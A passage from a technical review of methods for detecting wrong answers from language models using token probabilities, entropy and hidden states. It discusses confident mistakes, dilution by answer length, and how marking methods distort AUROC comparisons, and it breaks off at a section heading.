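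For a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per answer, five more samples would add 50,000 tokens. A service could generate them in parallel to limit the delay, but it would still pay for the computation.

### When all the samples agree

Sampling can't reveal a mistake that the model repeats every time. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, studied how often this happens and whether token probabilities can help. They drew ten answers per question from four models, three from OpenAI and one 70-billion-parameter Llama. The seven datasets covered general knowledge, finance, document questions and handwritten cheques, but not mathematics.

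All ten samples fell into one group on 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong, depending on the dataset. The share was lowest on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and highest on summaries of financial texts. Semantic entropy is zero in all these cases, as it is when the model answers a question correctly every time.

Token uncertainty detected some of the missed errors. In single-group cases, its median was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers had lower token uncertainty than the median right answer. A useless score would give about 50%, so the signal ranged from fairly helpful to slightly misleading. Where it failed, the model was both consistent and confident, so neither signal detected the error.

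Samples counted as "one group" may still have differed, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. Ten summaries of the same document will have similar embeddings even if they contain different errors, and two dates that differ only in the year may too. The true share of repeated mistakes is therefore probably lower than these figures suggest, especially for the summaries.

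Disagreement can also be harmless. One AmbigQA question asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives several of these has not necessarily made a mistake.

Combining the two signals can help because they fail on different questions. CoCoA, which needs no training, multiplies the uncertainty of the original answer by the average difference in meaning between that answer and the samples. It had the highest AUROC on AmbigQA with all four models. A trained classifier that used both signals led or tied in 11 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset, and came within 5 points of the best method in 20.

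These results don't show how well a single-answer score would complement sampling, because the token score, TopK, uses all ten answers. It averages entropy over them and adds a term for how much the model's confidence varies between them. For GPT-5.4, the interface returned only one candidate per token, which made the entropy term zero. TopK still beat standard semantic entropy on all seven datasets with that model, but it relied entirely on the variation in confidence between answers, which can't be measured from a single answer.

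### Sampling only the doubtful answers

A system could compute a quick score for every answer and draw more samples only when that score is inconclusive. It would accept answers with very low risk and send those with very high risk to a person. If 20 of every 100 answers needed more samples, the extra time in the OpenHalDet test would fall from 441 seconds to about 93, including 4.5 for perplexity.

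Using a second score makes sense only if it is better than the first on the answers that reach it. On mathematics, SelfCheckGPT-NLI could plausibly help with Llama 3.2 3B, where its AUROC was 10 points above perplexity's, but with Qwen 3 14B it would probably make decisions worse. Self-evaluation could be the second step instead, using less than half the compute of five samples. Someone would have to test either choice on labelled answers from the model in use.

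Pawar and colleagues tested a two-stage method in the opposite order. It draws all ten samples first and uses token uncertainty only when they form one group, so it saves no sampling. Starting with the single-sample score saves computation, but the system never asks the model again when that score accepts an answer. It will miss a confident mistake even if a second attempt would have contradicted it. Asking again for a small random share of the accepted answers would at least show how often that happens.

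## Why do confident mistakes go unflagged?

A single-sample detector fails to flag a wrong answer when the model generated its words with high confidence. Perplexity, entropy, NCI and fDBD measure that confidence in different ways, but none of them checks the answer against the facts.

### Doubt about the next token

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how sure a model is of its next token, which token entropy reflects, from how sure it is of its final answer. A model can also be sure of its final answer and still be wrong. Suppose a model is working out an average speed and has just written "(30 + 60) / 2 =". It might give "45" a probability of 0.99, and 95 of 100 continuations from that point might end with the same answer. The model would then be sure of both the token and the answer,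 but the answer would be wrong if the problem called for a different formula.

fDBD has the same limit. If a model is sure of a wrong token, its hidden state is deep inside that token's region and far from the boundaries with other tokens, so fDBD gives a reassuring score.

### Three kinds of confident mistake

The reasoning in this table is invented.

| Mistake | Question | Invented reasoning | Right answer |
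|---|---|---|---|
| Learned falsehood | Could an astronaut on the Moon see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye? | The wall is thousands of kilometres long. It is the only human-made structure visible from the Moon. So the answer is yes. | No |
| Wrong method | A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. What is its average speed? | The two speeds are 30 and 60. Their average is (30 + 60) / 2 = 45. The answer is 45 km/h. | 40 km/h |
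| Early slip | A school buys 7 boxes of 16 pencils and gives away 30. How many are left? | 7 × 16 = 102. 102 − 30 = 72. The answer is 72. | 82 |

Many texts repeat the claim about the Great Wall, so a model can learn it as fact and show no uncertainty anywhere in the answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) notes that drawing more samples may not expose such a systematic error either.

The arithmetic in the speed problem is correct. If there was any uncertainty in the model's output, it was probably at the choice to average the speeds, and everything after that choice is easy to predict.

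The solution to the pencil problem contains a slip, and the model may have been unsure of "102". But the later steps are correct given that number, so they look safe. Suppose the solution has 40 tokens, with a probability of 0.4 for the wrong digit and 0.99 for each of the others. Its perplexity is 1.03. A correct solution of the same length looks riskier, with a perplexity of 1.07, if ten of its tokens have a probability of 0.8 because other wordings were possible and the rest have 0.99.

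Models not specifically trained for long reasoning rarely go back to fix such slips. Kim and colleagues collected 4,800 solutions to mathematics problems from each of six such models. GPT-5, acting as a judge, found that in under 1% of these solutions the model started down a wrong path, detected the mistake, and reached the right answer.

The researchers also cut off wrong solutions by two base models at various points and let the models continue. When they continued from 90% of the way through, they almost never reached the right answer. Adding a short expression of doubt at the cut, such as "Wait, is that correct?", recovered around 15% of the wrong solutions across the experiment. The models could therefore fix some of their mistakes, but without such a cue they usually carried on as if the earlier steps were right.

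### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model could otherwise answer. They tested seven models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on short factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions:

1. Ask each question six times and keep it if the model answers correctly every time.
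2. Ask it again after a short preamble. In one preamble, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, a student named Bob only needs to pass a test.
3. Collect the answers that are now wrong.
4. Measure the model's certainty in each one by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, or semantic entropy.

The researchers then chose the certainty threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above it, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Some errors will always be above the threshold when right and wrong answers overlap in certainty, so this range alone does not show that confident errors are a distinct type.

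Comparing the two preambles gives better evidence that confident errors tend to recur on the same questions. With the base Mistral 7B model on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions that produced a confident error under either preamble did so under both. For randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was 5%.

The gap between the top two tokens is closely related to fDBD computed against a single competing token, and it also missed confident errors. This result is the closest thing to a direct test of fDBD's weakness, although it covers only the first token of a short answer.

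These errors do not match any of the three kinds in the table. The first step excludes learned falsehoods by requiring that the model can answer correctly, and the questions need no written reasoning. The preambles also provoked the errors, so the 10% to 40% range does not estimate what share of ordinary mistakes are confident.

### Early commitment to a wrong path

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) studied longer reasoning and proposed that a model can fail in two ways. In a committed failure, it settles on a wrong path early, and the later tokens give little indication of whether the answer is right. In persistent uncertainty, doubt builds up throughout the solution.

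To tell these apart, the researchers computed ten summaries of token uncertainty over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens and over the full solution. They trained a logistic regression on the summaries to predict failure, so the method is not training-free. They tested it on 23 model-task combinations in mathematics, science and programming, with models ranging from a 2-billion-parameter Qwen to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

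The researchers labelled 14 combinations "committed" because an early section of the solution predicted failure better than the full solution did, and labelled the other nine "persistent". They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 combinations, including all 14 committed ones. But they assigned the committed label based on that same result, so their predictions for that group had to hold.

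Thoria and colleagues measured accuracy with PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, on which guessing scores the same as the failure rate. In the committed combinations, using the best early section instead of the full solution raised PR-AUC by only 0.013 on average. Including the later tokens therefore does little harm, at least to a detector that learns how to weight its signals.

The theory also predicts that a committed model will repeat its wrong answer, which would make agreement between samples a poor guide to errors. The researchers drew 15 answers per question from three models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Agreement had a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for the uncertainty of a single answer, and it did much better even with the one model they had labelled committed. Many of that model's errors evidently did not recur in every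 sample.

### Programs that fail with high confidence

Code is useful for studying confident mistakes because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, ran four code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of Python tasks. In one example, a program that should check whether any two numbers in a list are close together is written fluently but uses the wrong method, comparing only neighbouring numbers.

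The table shows the average probability of the tokens in passing and failing programs.

| Model | HumanEval+, passing | HumanEval+, failing | BigCodeBench, passing | BigCodeBench, failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| OpenCoder | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.897 | 0.920 |

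Even the very small gaps on HumanEval+ carry some information, because confidence varies so little between programs. Perplexity had an AUROC of 62% to 67% there, and 52% to 62% on MBPP+, the third set of tasks. None of the 17 uncertainty scores tested on these two sets, including some that need several samples, exceeded 70% with any model.

On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use many software libraries, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder were more confident in their failing programs than in their passing ones. For each model, the 114 programs with the highest confidence all failed. A random 114 would have included about seven passing programs from CodeLlama and about nine from Qwen2.5-Coder. Keeping only the most confident programs would therefore have made the results worse.

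This reversal may have occurred because some failing programs were highly predictable text, such as repeated lines, rather than plausible programs with a hidden fault. The two models passed only 6.5% and 8.2% of the BigCodeBench tasks, although Qwen2.5-Coder passed 71% on HumanEval+, and their failing programs varied much more in confidence than their passing ones. Rathnasuriya and Yang did not break the failures down by type, so the small gaps on HumanEval+ are more reliable evidence about ordinary bugs.

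### When wrong solutions do show more doubt

The evidence from mathematics is mixed. Kim and colleagues plotted token entropy as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the base version of Qwen3 14B worked through AIME24, the 2024 competition problems. Entropy fell at a similar rate in right and wrong solutions. But the plot is an illustration, and they gave no detection score with it. Mean entropy depends on how high the curves are as well as how fast they fall, so it could still differ between right and wrong solutions. Each model also solved only about five of the 30 problems with greedy decoding, so there were few correct solutions to compare.

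*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) found a clearer difference. Wrong solutions had higher average entropy than correct ones in all 12 model versions. These were Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, before and after several kinds of reinforcement learning that reward correct final answers.

Wrong answers also had higher entropy when compared with right answers to the same questions, although in two versions the difference could have been due to chance. In the REWIND experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones on most problems.

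A detector can be weak despite these findings, because group averages can differ reliably even when individual answers overlap heavily. When Zhou and colleagues tested newer reasoning models, entropy was no better than chance at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question.

The studies also used questions of different difficulty. For the same-question comparison, Yu and colleagues needed at least eight right and eight wrong answers per question. This left 40 to 57 of their 200 questions and excluded those that a model almost always got wrong. Most AIME24 questions are of that kind for the models Kim and colleagues used.

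On hard problems, a model can also get stuck repeating itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the solution can have low average entropy without reaching an answer. GPT-5 classified at least half of the wrong solutions in Kim and colleagues' data as having broken down in some way, including through repetition and loops. In one case, the base version of Qwen3 8B was still restating the same identity at step 245.

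The type of task probably matters too. A program that fails on one unusual input may differ from a correct one by only a few tokens, while a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can differ from a correct one throughout. None of these studies varied one factor at a time, so they do not show how much each factor contributes.

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* that helps explain why low entropy is ambiguous. They took right and wrong solutions to 20 problems per model from the base versions of Qwen3 4B and 8B. In each solution, they picked confident and uncertain stretches of 32 tokens and sampled 64 new continuations from the start of each. The figures are the percentages of continuations that reached the right answer.

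| Original solution | Model | From a confident stretch | From an uncertain stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Qwen3 4B | 57.8 | 39.0 |
| Right | Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | 41.8 |
| Wrong | Qwen3 4B | 7.0 | 16.3 |
| Wrong | Qwen3 8B | 3.2 | 15.9 |

When the model started from a confident stretch, the original outcome was more likely to recur, whether it was right or wrong. Low entropy therefore suggests that the outcome is largely settled, but not whether it is right.

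### Does further training hide the doubt?

Developers usually train a base model further, on instructions and human preferences and often with reinforcement learning. This further training tends to concentrate the model's probabilities on fewer continuations. Thoria and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang, Li and Holtzman, which found that it cut the effective number of continuations by a factor of two to five. OpenAI had already reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after further training.

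Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It can get worse without lowering AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

In one test, Simhi and colleagues found that Mistral was more certain of its errors after instruction tuning. About 20% of the base model's errors had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's errors had a certainty of at least 0.9. A threshold that worked for the base model would miss many more errors after tuning, but this comparison does not show whether the ranking of answers by certainty got worse.

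Rathnasuriya and Yang measured the ranking directly on MBPP+, using base and instruction-tuned versions of two code models.

| Measure | OpenCoder, base | OpenCoder, tuned | DeepSeek-Coder, base | DeepSeek-Coder, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of average confidence (%) | 52.3 | 50.9 | 43.9 | 56.5 |
| AUROC of average entropy (%) | 49.2 | 52.4 | 44.2 | 56.7 |

After tuning, both models were more confident in their failing programs. OpenCoder's average confidence in these programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, and its average entropy halved. Yet tuning made no clear difference to OpenCoder's AUROC, and it improved DeepSeek-Coder's by about 13 points, from below chance to slightly above it.

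Results from Liu and colleagues also count against a general loss of information from instruction tuning. On CSQA, fDBD's AUROC was about 5 points higher with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B than with the base version. The two versions wrote different answers and made different mistakes, so tuning may not have caused the increase, but it didn't make fDBD useless.

Reinforcement learning can reduce entropy much further. GTPO, one of the methods Yu and colleagues tested, drove it close to zero within the first quarter of training. In the same-question comparison, wrong answers still had clearly higher entropy than right ones with the other training methods, but the difference was no longer clear in the two models trained with GTPO. The problem may therefore be an extreme loss of entropy rather than reinforcement learning in general, though the study used one model family and trained each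 model once.

Scores based on the logit gap might work better in such models, since the gap still varies when the probabilities are all close to 1. No one appears to have tested these scores on the GTPO models, and they would help only if wrong answers had smaller gaps than right ones.

### Can hidden states catch what probabilities miss?

No one appears to have tested whether NCI or fDBD catches mistakes that have high token probabilities. Liu and colleagues report only the AUROC over all answers. Their test on TruthfulQA comes closest, because its questions invite common misconceptions. NCI beat perplexity there by about 4 points, but the wrong answers included both confident and hesitant ones, and the gain could have come from either.

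There is little reason to expect a large gain, because both scores still measure doubt about the next token.

Trained detectors can look for other patterns in the hidden states, but their results are not very encouraging either. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that draw on what the model associates with the subject from those that do not. An example of the first kind is giving the city where a scientist worked as her birthplace. Detectors based on hidden states did significantly worse on this kind. The paper's explanation is that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, and a model can recall something relevant and still give a false answer.

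Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much a detector improves when it uses the model's hidden states as well as information from its output. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.4 percentage points on open-ended questions and 3.9 points on multiple-choice ones. Much of what a probe learns from hidden states therefore seems to be available from the output too. These figures are averages over all answers, so the benefit could be larger for confident ones.

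Rathnasuriya and Yang found a more hopeful sign in the hidden states of CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+. They measured the effective rank, which is how many directions the hidden states of a program's tokens spread over. It was higher for failing programs in many middle and later layers. The researchers describe this as exploratory and report no detection score.

Longer programs have more tokens to spread out, so length could explain part of the difference. The pattern also seems to be the reverse of the one D2HScore relies on, which treats closely grouped hidden states as a sign of error. The two methods measure spread differently and were developed on different tasks, but a user would need to know whether wide or narrow spread signals an error.

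Researchers could test this directly with a simple experiment that takes the fifth of a model's answers with the lowest perplexity and measures how well fDBD separates right from wrong answers within that group. An AUROC near 50% would mean that fDBD adds nothing where perplexity fails. Liu and colleagues' existing answers would be enough for a first attempt, provided the group contained enough mistakes.

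Detectors that use hidden states are most likely to catch errors like those Simhi and colleagues provoked, because the model can produce the right answer in another context and its hidden states may contain some trace of that answer. There may be no such trace when the model has learned a falsehood as a fact, in which case only evidence from outside the model can reveal the error.

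## How do the length and form of the answer affect accuracy?

Even when a model's output is uncertain at the point of a mistake, a detector can lose that signal by combining the tokens into one score. NCI, fDBD, perplexity and mean token entropy all average over the answer, so one bad token affects the score less in a longer answer.

### How averaging hides a mistake

Suppose each ordinary token carries 0.1 units of uncertainty and one faulty token carries 2.0. In a five-token answer, the mean uncertainty is (4 × 0.1 + 2.0) / 5 = 0.48, nearly five times the 0.10 of an answer with no fault. In a 200-token answer, it is (199 × 0.1 + 2.0) / 200, or about 0.11. A correct answer that could be worded in slightly more ways could easily score higher.

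This dilution happens only when the uncertainty is concentrated in a few tokens. If a wrong solution has 0.12 units of uncertainty per token throughout, a longer answer helps detection because random variation between tokens averages out. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per token and independent tokens, chance would move the mean of five tokens by about 0.13, but the mean of 200 tokens by only about 0.02.

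Real solutions may fall between these extremes. Grünefeld and colleagues plotted entropy over the course of GSM8K solutions by Qwen 2.5. The curves for right and wrong solutions fell in a similar way and differed clearly only in some sections. Averaging entropy over the whole solution mixes those sections with the uninformative ones.

### Very short answers

Liu and colleagues report that the advantage of NCI and fDBD can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long. They give no figures for this and leave investigating the cause to future work.

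One possible cause, judging from the formulas, is that perplexity and the average logit gap can rank answers differently when there are several tokens to average. If an answer is a single token with only two plausible candidates, both measures rank answers in the same order, because both depend only on the top candidate's probability. Now suppose each token still has two plausible candidates, but answer A has two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9999, and answer B has two with 0.8 each. Perplexity ranks A as riskier (1.29 against 1.25), while the average logit gap ranks B as riskier because B's gap is smaller (1.4 against 4.8).

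fDBD also divides the gap by distances, so it need not match perplexity exactly on one-token answers. But it probably has little to add there. That is different from being inaccurate, since simple entropy scores reached AUROCs of 75% to 81% on TriviaQA in earlier tests.

### Giving more weight to the doubtful tokens

One way to counter dilution is to replace the plain average. The table shows several alternatives applied to the invented 200-token answer, with the faulty token somewhere in the middle.

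| Way of combining the tokens | No faulty token | One faulty token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 200 tokens | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Mean of the 20 most uncertain tokens | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Highest mean of any 20-token step | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Single most uncertain token | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Mean of the last 5 tokens (the final answer) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The maximum looks best here only because the correct answer has no tokens that score high merely because several wordings are possible. Suppose 1% of the tokens in correct answers reach 2.0 for this reason. A five-token correct answer would then have a 5% chance of containing such a token, and a 200-token one an 87% chance. In the REWIND experiment on mathematics problems, the highest entropy of any token did worse than the mean.

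One compromise is to average over only the most doubtful part of the answer. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages the probabilities of the least likely 10% of tokens, on the grounds that many high-probability tokens are generic. The paper uses this score to choose which solutions to grade when comparing models. Using the mean log-probability of all tokens instead ranked the models almost identically (correlation 0.98), so the choice mattered little for that purpose. However, ranking models does not test how well a score finds wrong answers.

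*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) averages the model's token confidence over overlapping windows of text, then scores the solution by its lowest-confidence window, the lowest 10% of windows, or its final portion. The lowest 10% and the final portion both separated right from wrong solutions better than the mean confidence over the whole solution did.

### Does the worst window only measure length?

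A later paper, *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026), casts doubt on the lowest-window score. Mallappa sampled 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and used windows of 2,048 tokens. The AUROC percentages below compare only solutions to the same problem.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the lowest window | 58.5 | 62.5 |
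| Length alone (longer means riskier) | 71.5 | 63.6 |
| Lowest window, with the effect of length removed | 48.6 | 52.0 |

Counting the tokens in an answer detected hallucinations at least as well as measuring confidence did. When Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score was no better than guessing.

This is partly because confidence drifts slowly over the course of a solution, so a longer solution has more chances to contain a low stretch. When Mallappa extended the scored part of the same MATH500 solution from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest-window score fell by 0.74 on average. With the tokens shuffled to remove the slow drift, the score fell by only 0.15.

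Returning to the plain average does not solve the problem, since mean confidence also did no better than chance once the effect of length was removed. This test is strict, though, because if a mistake makes the model less confident and its answer longer, removing the effect of length also removes some real information about the mistake. A user could still get that information more simply by counting tokens.

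The study used one small model, and only 31 MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. It did not test NCI or fDBD.

### Scoring only the final answer

Scoring only the final answer keeps ordinary words in the reasoning from affecting the score, but the reasoning may already have determined that answer. If a model has just argued for option B, it will likely give "B" a high probability even if the argument is wrong.

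*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three sets of multiple-choice questions. It scored each answer by the model's probabilities for the answer token, first when the model answered directly and then when it reasoned step by step. Both models have 8 billion parameters, and the DeepSeek model is a version of Llama trained to reason. All figures are percentages.

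| Model | Questions | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning | AUROC, direct | AUROC, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | ARC-Challenge | 90.5 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | CSQA | 90.2 | 95.0 | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | MMLU | 80.8 | 91.6 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek | ARC-Challenge | 67.4 | 87.9 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek | CSQA | 59.3 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek | MMLU | 54.6 | 77.4 | 71.8 | 64.2 |

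Reasoning made the models more accurate but made their remaining mistakes harder to detect. Entropy over the answer options fell by about half or more for Llama and by more than 85% for DeepSeek.

Some of the fall in AUROC may occur because reasoning corrects the errors that were easiest to detect and leaves the confident ones, even if it does not change the model's confidence in those. Llama's AUROC on ARC-Challenge is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 5 points, because its accuracy implies only about 27 wrong answers. The result on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, is much more certain.

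Zhou and colleagues found that the final answer was more informative than the whole response. This does not necessarily contradict the previous finding, because the two studies made different comparisons. The final answer could be the most informative part of a reasoned response and still be less informative than an answer given without reasoning.

### Finding the faulty step

Scoring each step separately reduces dilution and could also show a reader where to look.

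In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues examined competition mathematics solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They split the solutions at blank lines, and Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment was valid, with people checking its judgments. More than 85% of the transitions from a valid segment to an invalid one were in the first 30% of the solution. Average entropy rose sharply at these transitions.

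One training-free method compares the entropy of the first token after a blank line with the entropies so far in the same solution. When the new value is unusually high, the method tries alternative continuations.

A spike in uncertainty does not always indicate a mistake. Mallappa found that confidence fell by about 1 to 1.3 standard deviations at words such as "Wait", and that the dip had the same shape in right and wrong solutions. On MATH500, wrong solutions contained slightly more of these words than right ones (6.7 per thousand tokens versus 5.8).

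*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) tests entropy as a score for individual steps, alongside a trained method based on hidden-state transport geometry. The trained method averages the hidden states within each step and treats the solution as a path from one average to the next. The "transport cost" of a move along this path is its average squared distance from the moves seen in correct reasoning. The teacher version uses the correct labels to compute this, so it cannot work on new answers. A second network, the student, learns to imitate the teacher from hidden states alone.

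The table shows results on two sets of mathematics solutions with marked steps. "First error" is the percentage of solutions in which the method correctly located the first mistake.

| Method | Needs training | ProcessBench, AUROC | ProcessBench, first error | PRM800K, AUROC | PRM800K, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | No | 57.1 | 46.3 | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Token perplexity | No | 51.2 | 43.2 | 45.8 | 39.0 |
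| Linear probe | Yes | 67.8 | 24.4 | 91.3 | 68.8 |
| Student | Yes | 75.0 | 34.4 | 99.8 | 92.9 |

At the step level, the untrained scores did little better than guessing. This need not contradict the entropy spikes, which are averages over many solutions. The models in this test were also reading solutions from the benchmarks, so their entropy did not reflect uncertainty while writing.

The student's near-perfect AUROC on PRM800K should also be read with caution. Alvarez and Baheri count every step after the first error as wrong, so a network can gain accuracy by giving later steps higher scores, whatever they contain. The student also transferred badly, with an AUROC of 33% to 59% on a language model it had not trained on and 51% to 63% on a new dataset.

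*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a trained detector that updates its score as the model writes. One probe evaluates the latest step, and another uses the result to estimate whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. The study used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Claude 4.5 supplied the training labels.

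Lu and colleagues found that dilution affects hidden states as well as uncertainty scores. If a probe uses the average hidden state of all tokens so far, the twentieth step contributes only about a twentieth of that average. They therefore average only within the current step and give later tokens more weight, up to 2.7 times the weight of the first token. This raised the AUROC for individual steps from 82% to 88% with Llama, from 81% to 87% with Qwen, and from 90% to 93% with a DeepSeek model. Even so, the AUROC with Llama fell from about 89% in the first third of the reasoning to 82% in the last third.

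### Wrong solutions are often longer

Length alone can be a strong signal that an answer is wrong. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared right and wrong answers to the same mathematics problems from two small reasoning models. The wrong answers were longer on average, by 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong answer was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, though the lengths overlapped considerably.

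Length predicts errors less reliably on new data. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length had an AUROC of 84% to 93% on MATH-500 with eight models, but lost 8 to 22 points on other kinds of data. The relationship between length and accuracy also depends on the model. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from a peak of 93% for solutions of moderate length to 44% for the longest tenth, while QwQ-32B's fell by only about 27 points.

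Averaged scores can move in the wrong direction as answers get longer. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found that perplexity and mean token entropy fell with length on GSM8K, so longer solutions looked safer even though they were less accurate. In Mallappa's GSM8K data, however, mean confidence fell as solutions got longer. Mallappa used a reasoning model and compared solutions to the same problem, and either difference could explain the reversal.

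Vashurin and colleagues correct for length by fitting a straight line to past scores and subtracting the value it predicts:

corrected uncertainty = uncertainty − uncertainty expected at this length

This correction is enough for translation, where quality hardly depends on length, and it needs no labels. For mathematics, they also fit a second line, of accuracy against length, and subtract the accuracy expected at each solution's length, which makes long solutions look riskier again. Fitting that line requires labelled answers, so the correction is no longer training-free for such tasks.

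Liu and colleagues did not include answer length among their baselines, so it is unclear how closely a token count could match fDBD's accuracy.

### When the marking also depends on length

A detector can also look more accurate than it is when the method used to mark answers shares its bias towards short answers. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra". ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, gives this correct sentence an F1 score of only 0.2, because eight of its nine words are not in the reference. A threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 would therefore mark it wrong. Sequence probability also rates longer answers as riskier, so flagging this correct answer as a hallucination would raise its measured accuracy.

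Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that errors in marking answers as correct or incorrect can distort comparisons between detectors. Random errors pull every AUROC towards 50% without favouring any method. Errors that correlate with a detector's score can raise or lower its AUROC, and more data will not remove this bias.

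They then tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of marking answers, on four question-answering datasets and four models. The ranking of the methods depended on how the answers were marked. Answer length alone was competitive when programs marked answers by comparing words or embeddings, but it came last when a language model judged them. The language-model judges agreed best with human ratings on a set of 450 answers.

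*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the marking method can change perplexity's AUROC. The table compares the percentages when answers are marked with ROUGE-L or GPT-4o-mini, for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 85.2 | 58.4 | 70.9 | 70.0 |
| SQuAD | 51.6 | 50.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
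| TriviaQA | 84.3 | 62.7 | 73.3 | 78.9 |

With Mistral, perplexity appeared to be an excellent detector on two datasets, but not when the answers were marked differently. Changing the marking made much less difference with Llama, so its effect depends on how a particular model phrases its answers.

This also complicates the rest of Cheng and colleagues' evidence on reasoning. They tested eight detectors on questions and summaries with free-form answers, using four models, three ways of prompting for reasoning, and two ways of marking the answers. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%, not far above the 50% expected if the changes were random.

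Perplexity's AUROC fell in 41 of 48 combinations when answers were marked by comparing text, but in only 23 when they were marked by comparing meaning. Longer answers and stricter text matching may therefore account for much of the apparent harm. This explanation does not apply to the multiple-choice tests, where a program only checks a letter.

It does not apply to Liu and colleagues' main tests either, since they marked only the final letter or number.

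### Where a score can be expected to hold

The evidence for NCI and fDBD is strongest for solutions of a few sentences that end in a letter or number. For answers of one or two words, perplexity will probably do about as well. For reasoning of thousands of tokens, a score is worth using only if it outperforms a token count on the same model and kind of problem. Long prose is the least promising case, since sequence probability was no better than chance on ProbeDrift's long answers. No one appears to have tested NCI or fDBD on such text.

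Answers that share a threshold should also have similar lengths and formats. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.2 catches the faulty token in a five-token answer but misses the same fault in a 200-token answer.

Reporting accuracy separately for each range of lengths would expose such failures. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a trained detector. When the answers were split into quarters by length, the detector's AUROC was between 95% and 98% in every quarter, but it was 87% in the longest tenth. That tenth had only 31 answers, so the lower figure could be due to chance.

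## What does it take to use such a detector in practice?

Liu and colleagues evaluate NCI and fDBD only by AUROC, so users still have to choose a threshold. A threshold that works for one model may not work for another. NCI, for example, grows with the length of the token weight vectors, which varies between models.

The simplest way to set a threshold needs no labelled answers. A team that can check 100 of every 1,000 answers can flag the 10% that the detector scores as riskiest. This keeps the workload fixed, but the team won't know how many wrong answers it is missing.

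Measuring how many errors a detector catches requires labeled answers, and the rarer the errors, the more answers people have to label. If a model gets 5% of its answers wrong, someone has to label about 1,000 answers to find 50 wrong ones. If the detector catches 35 of those 50, its estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 83%.

### Limiting false alarms

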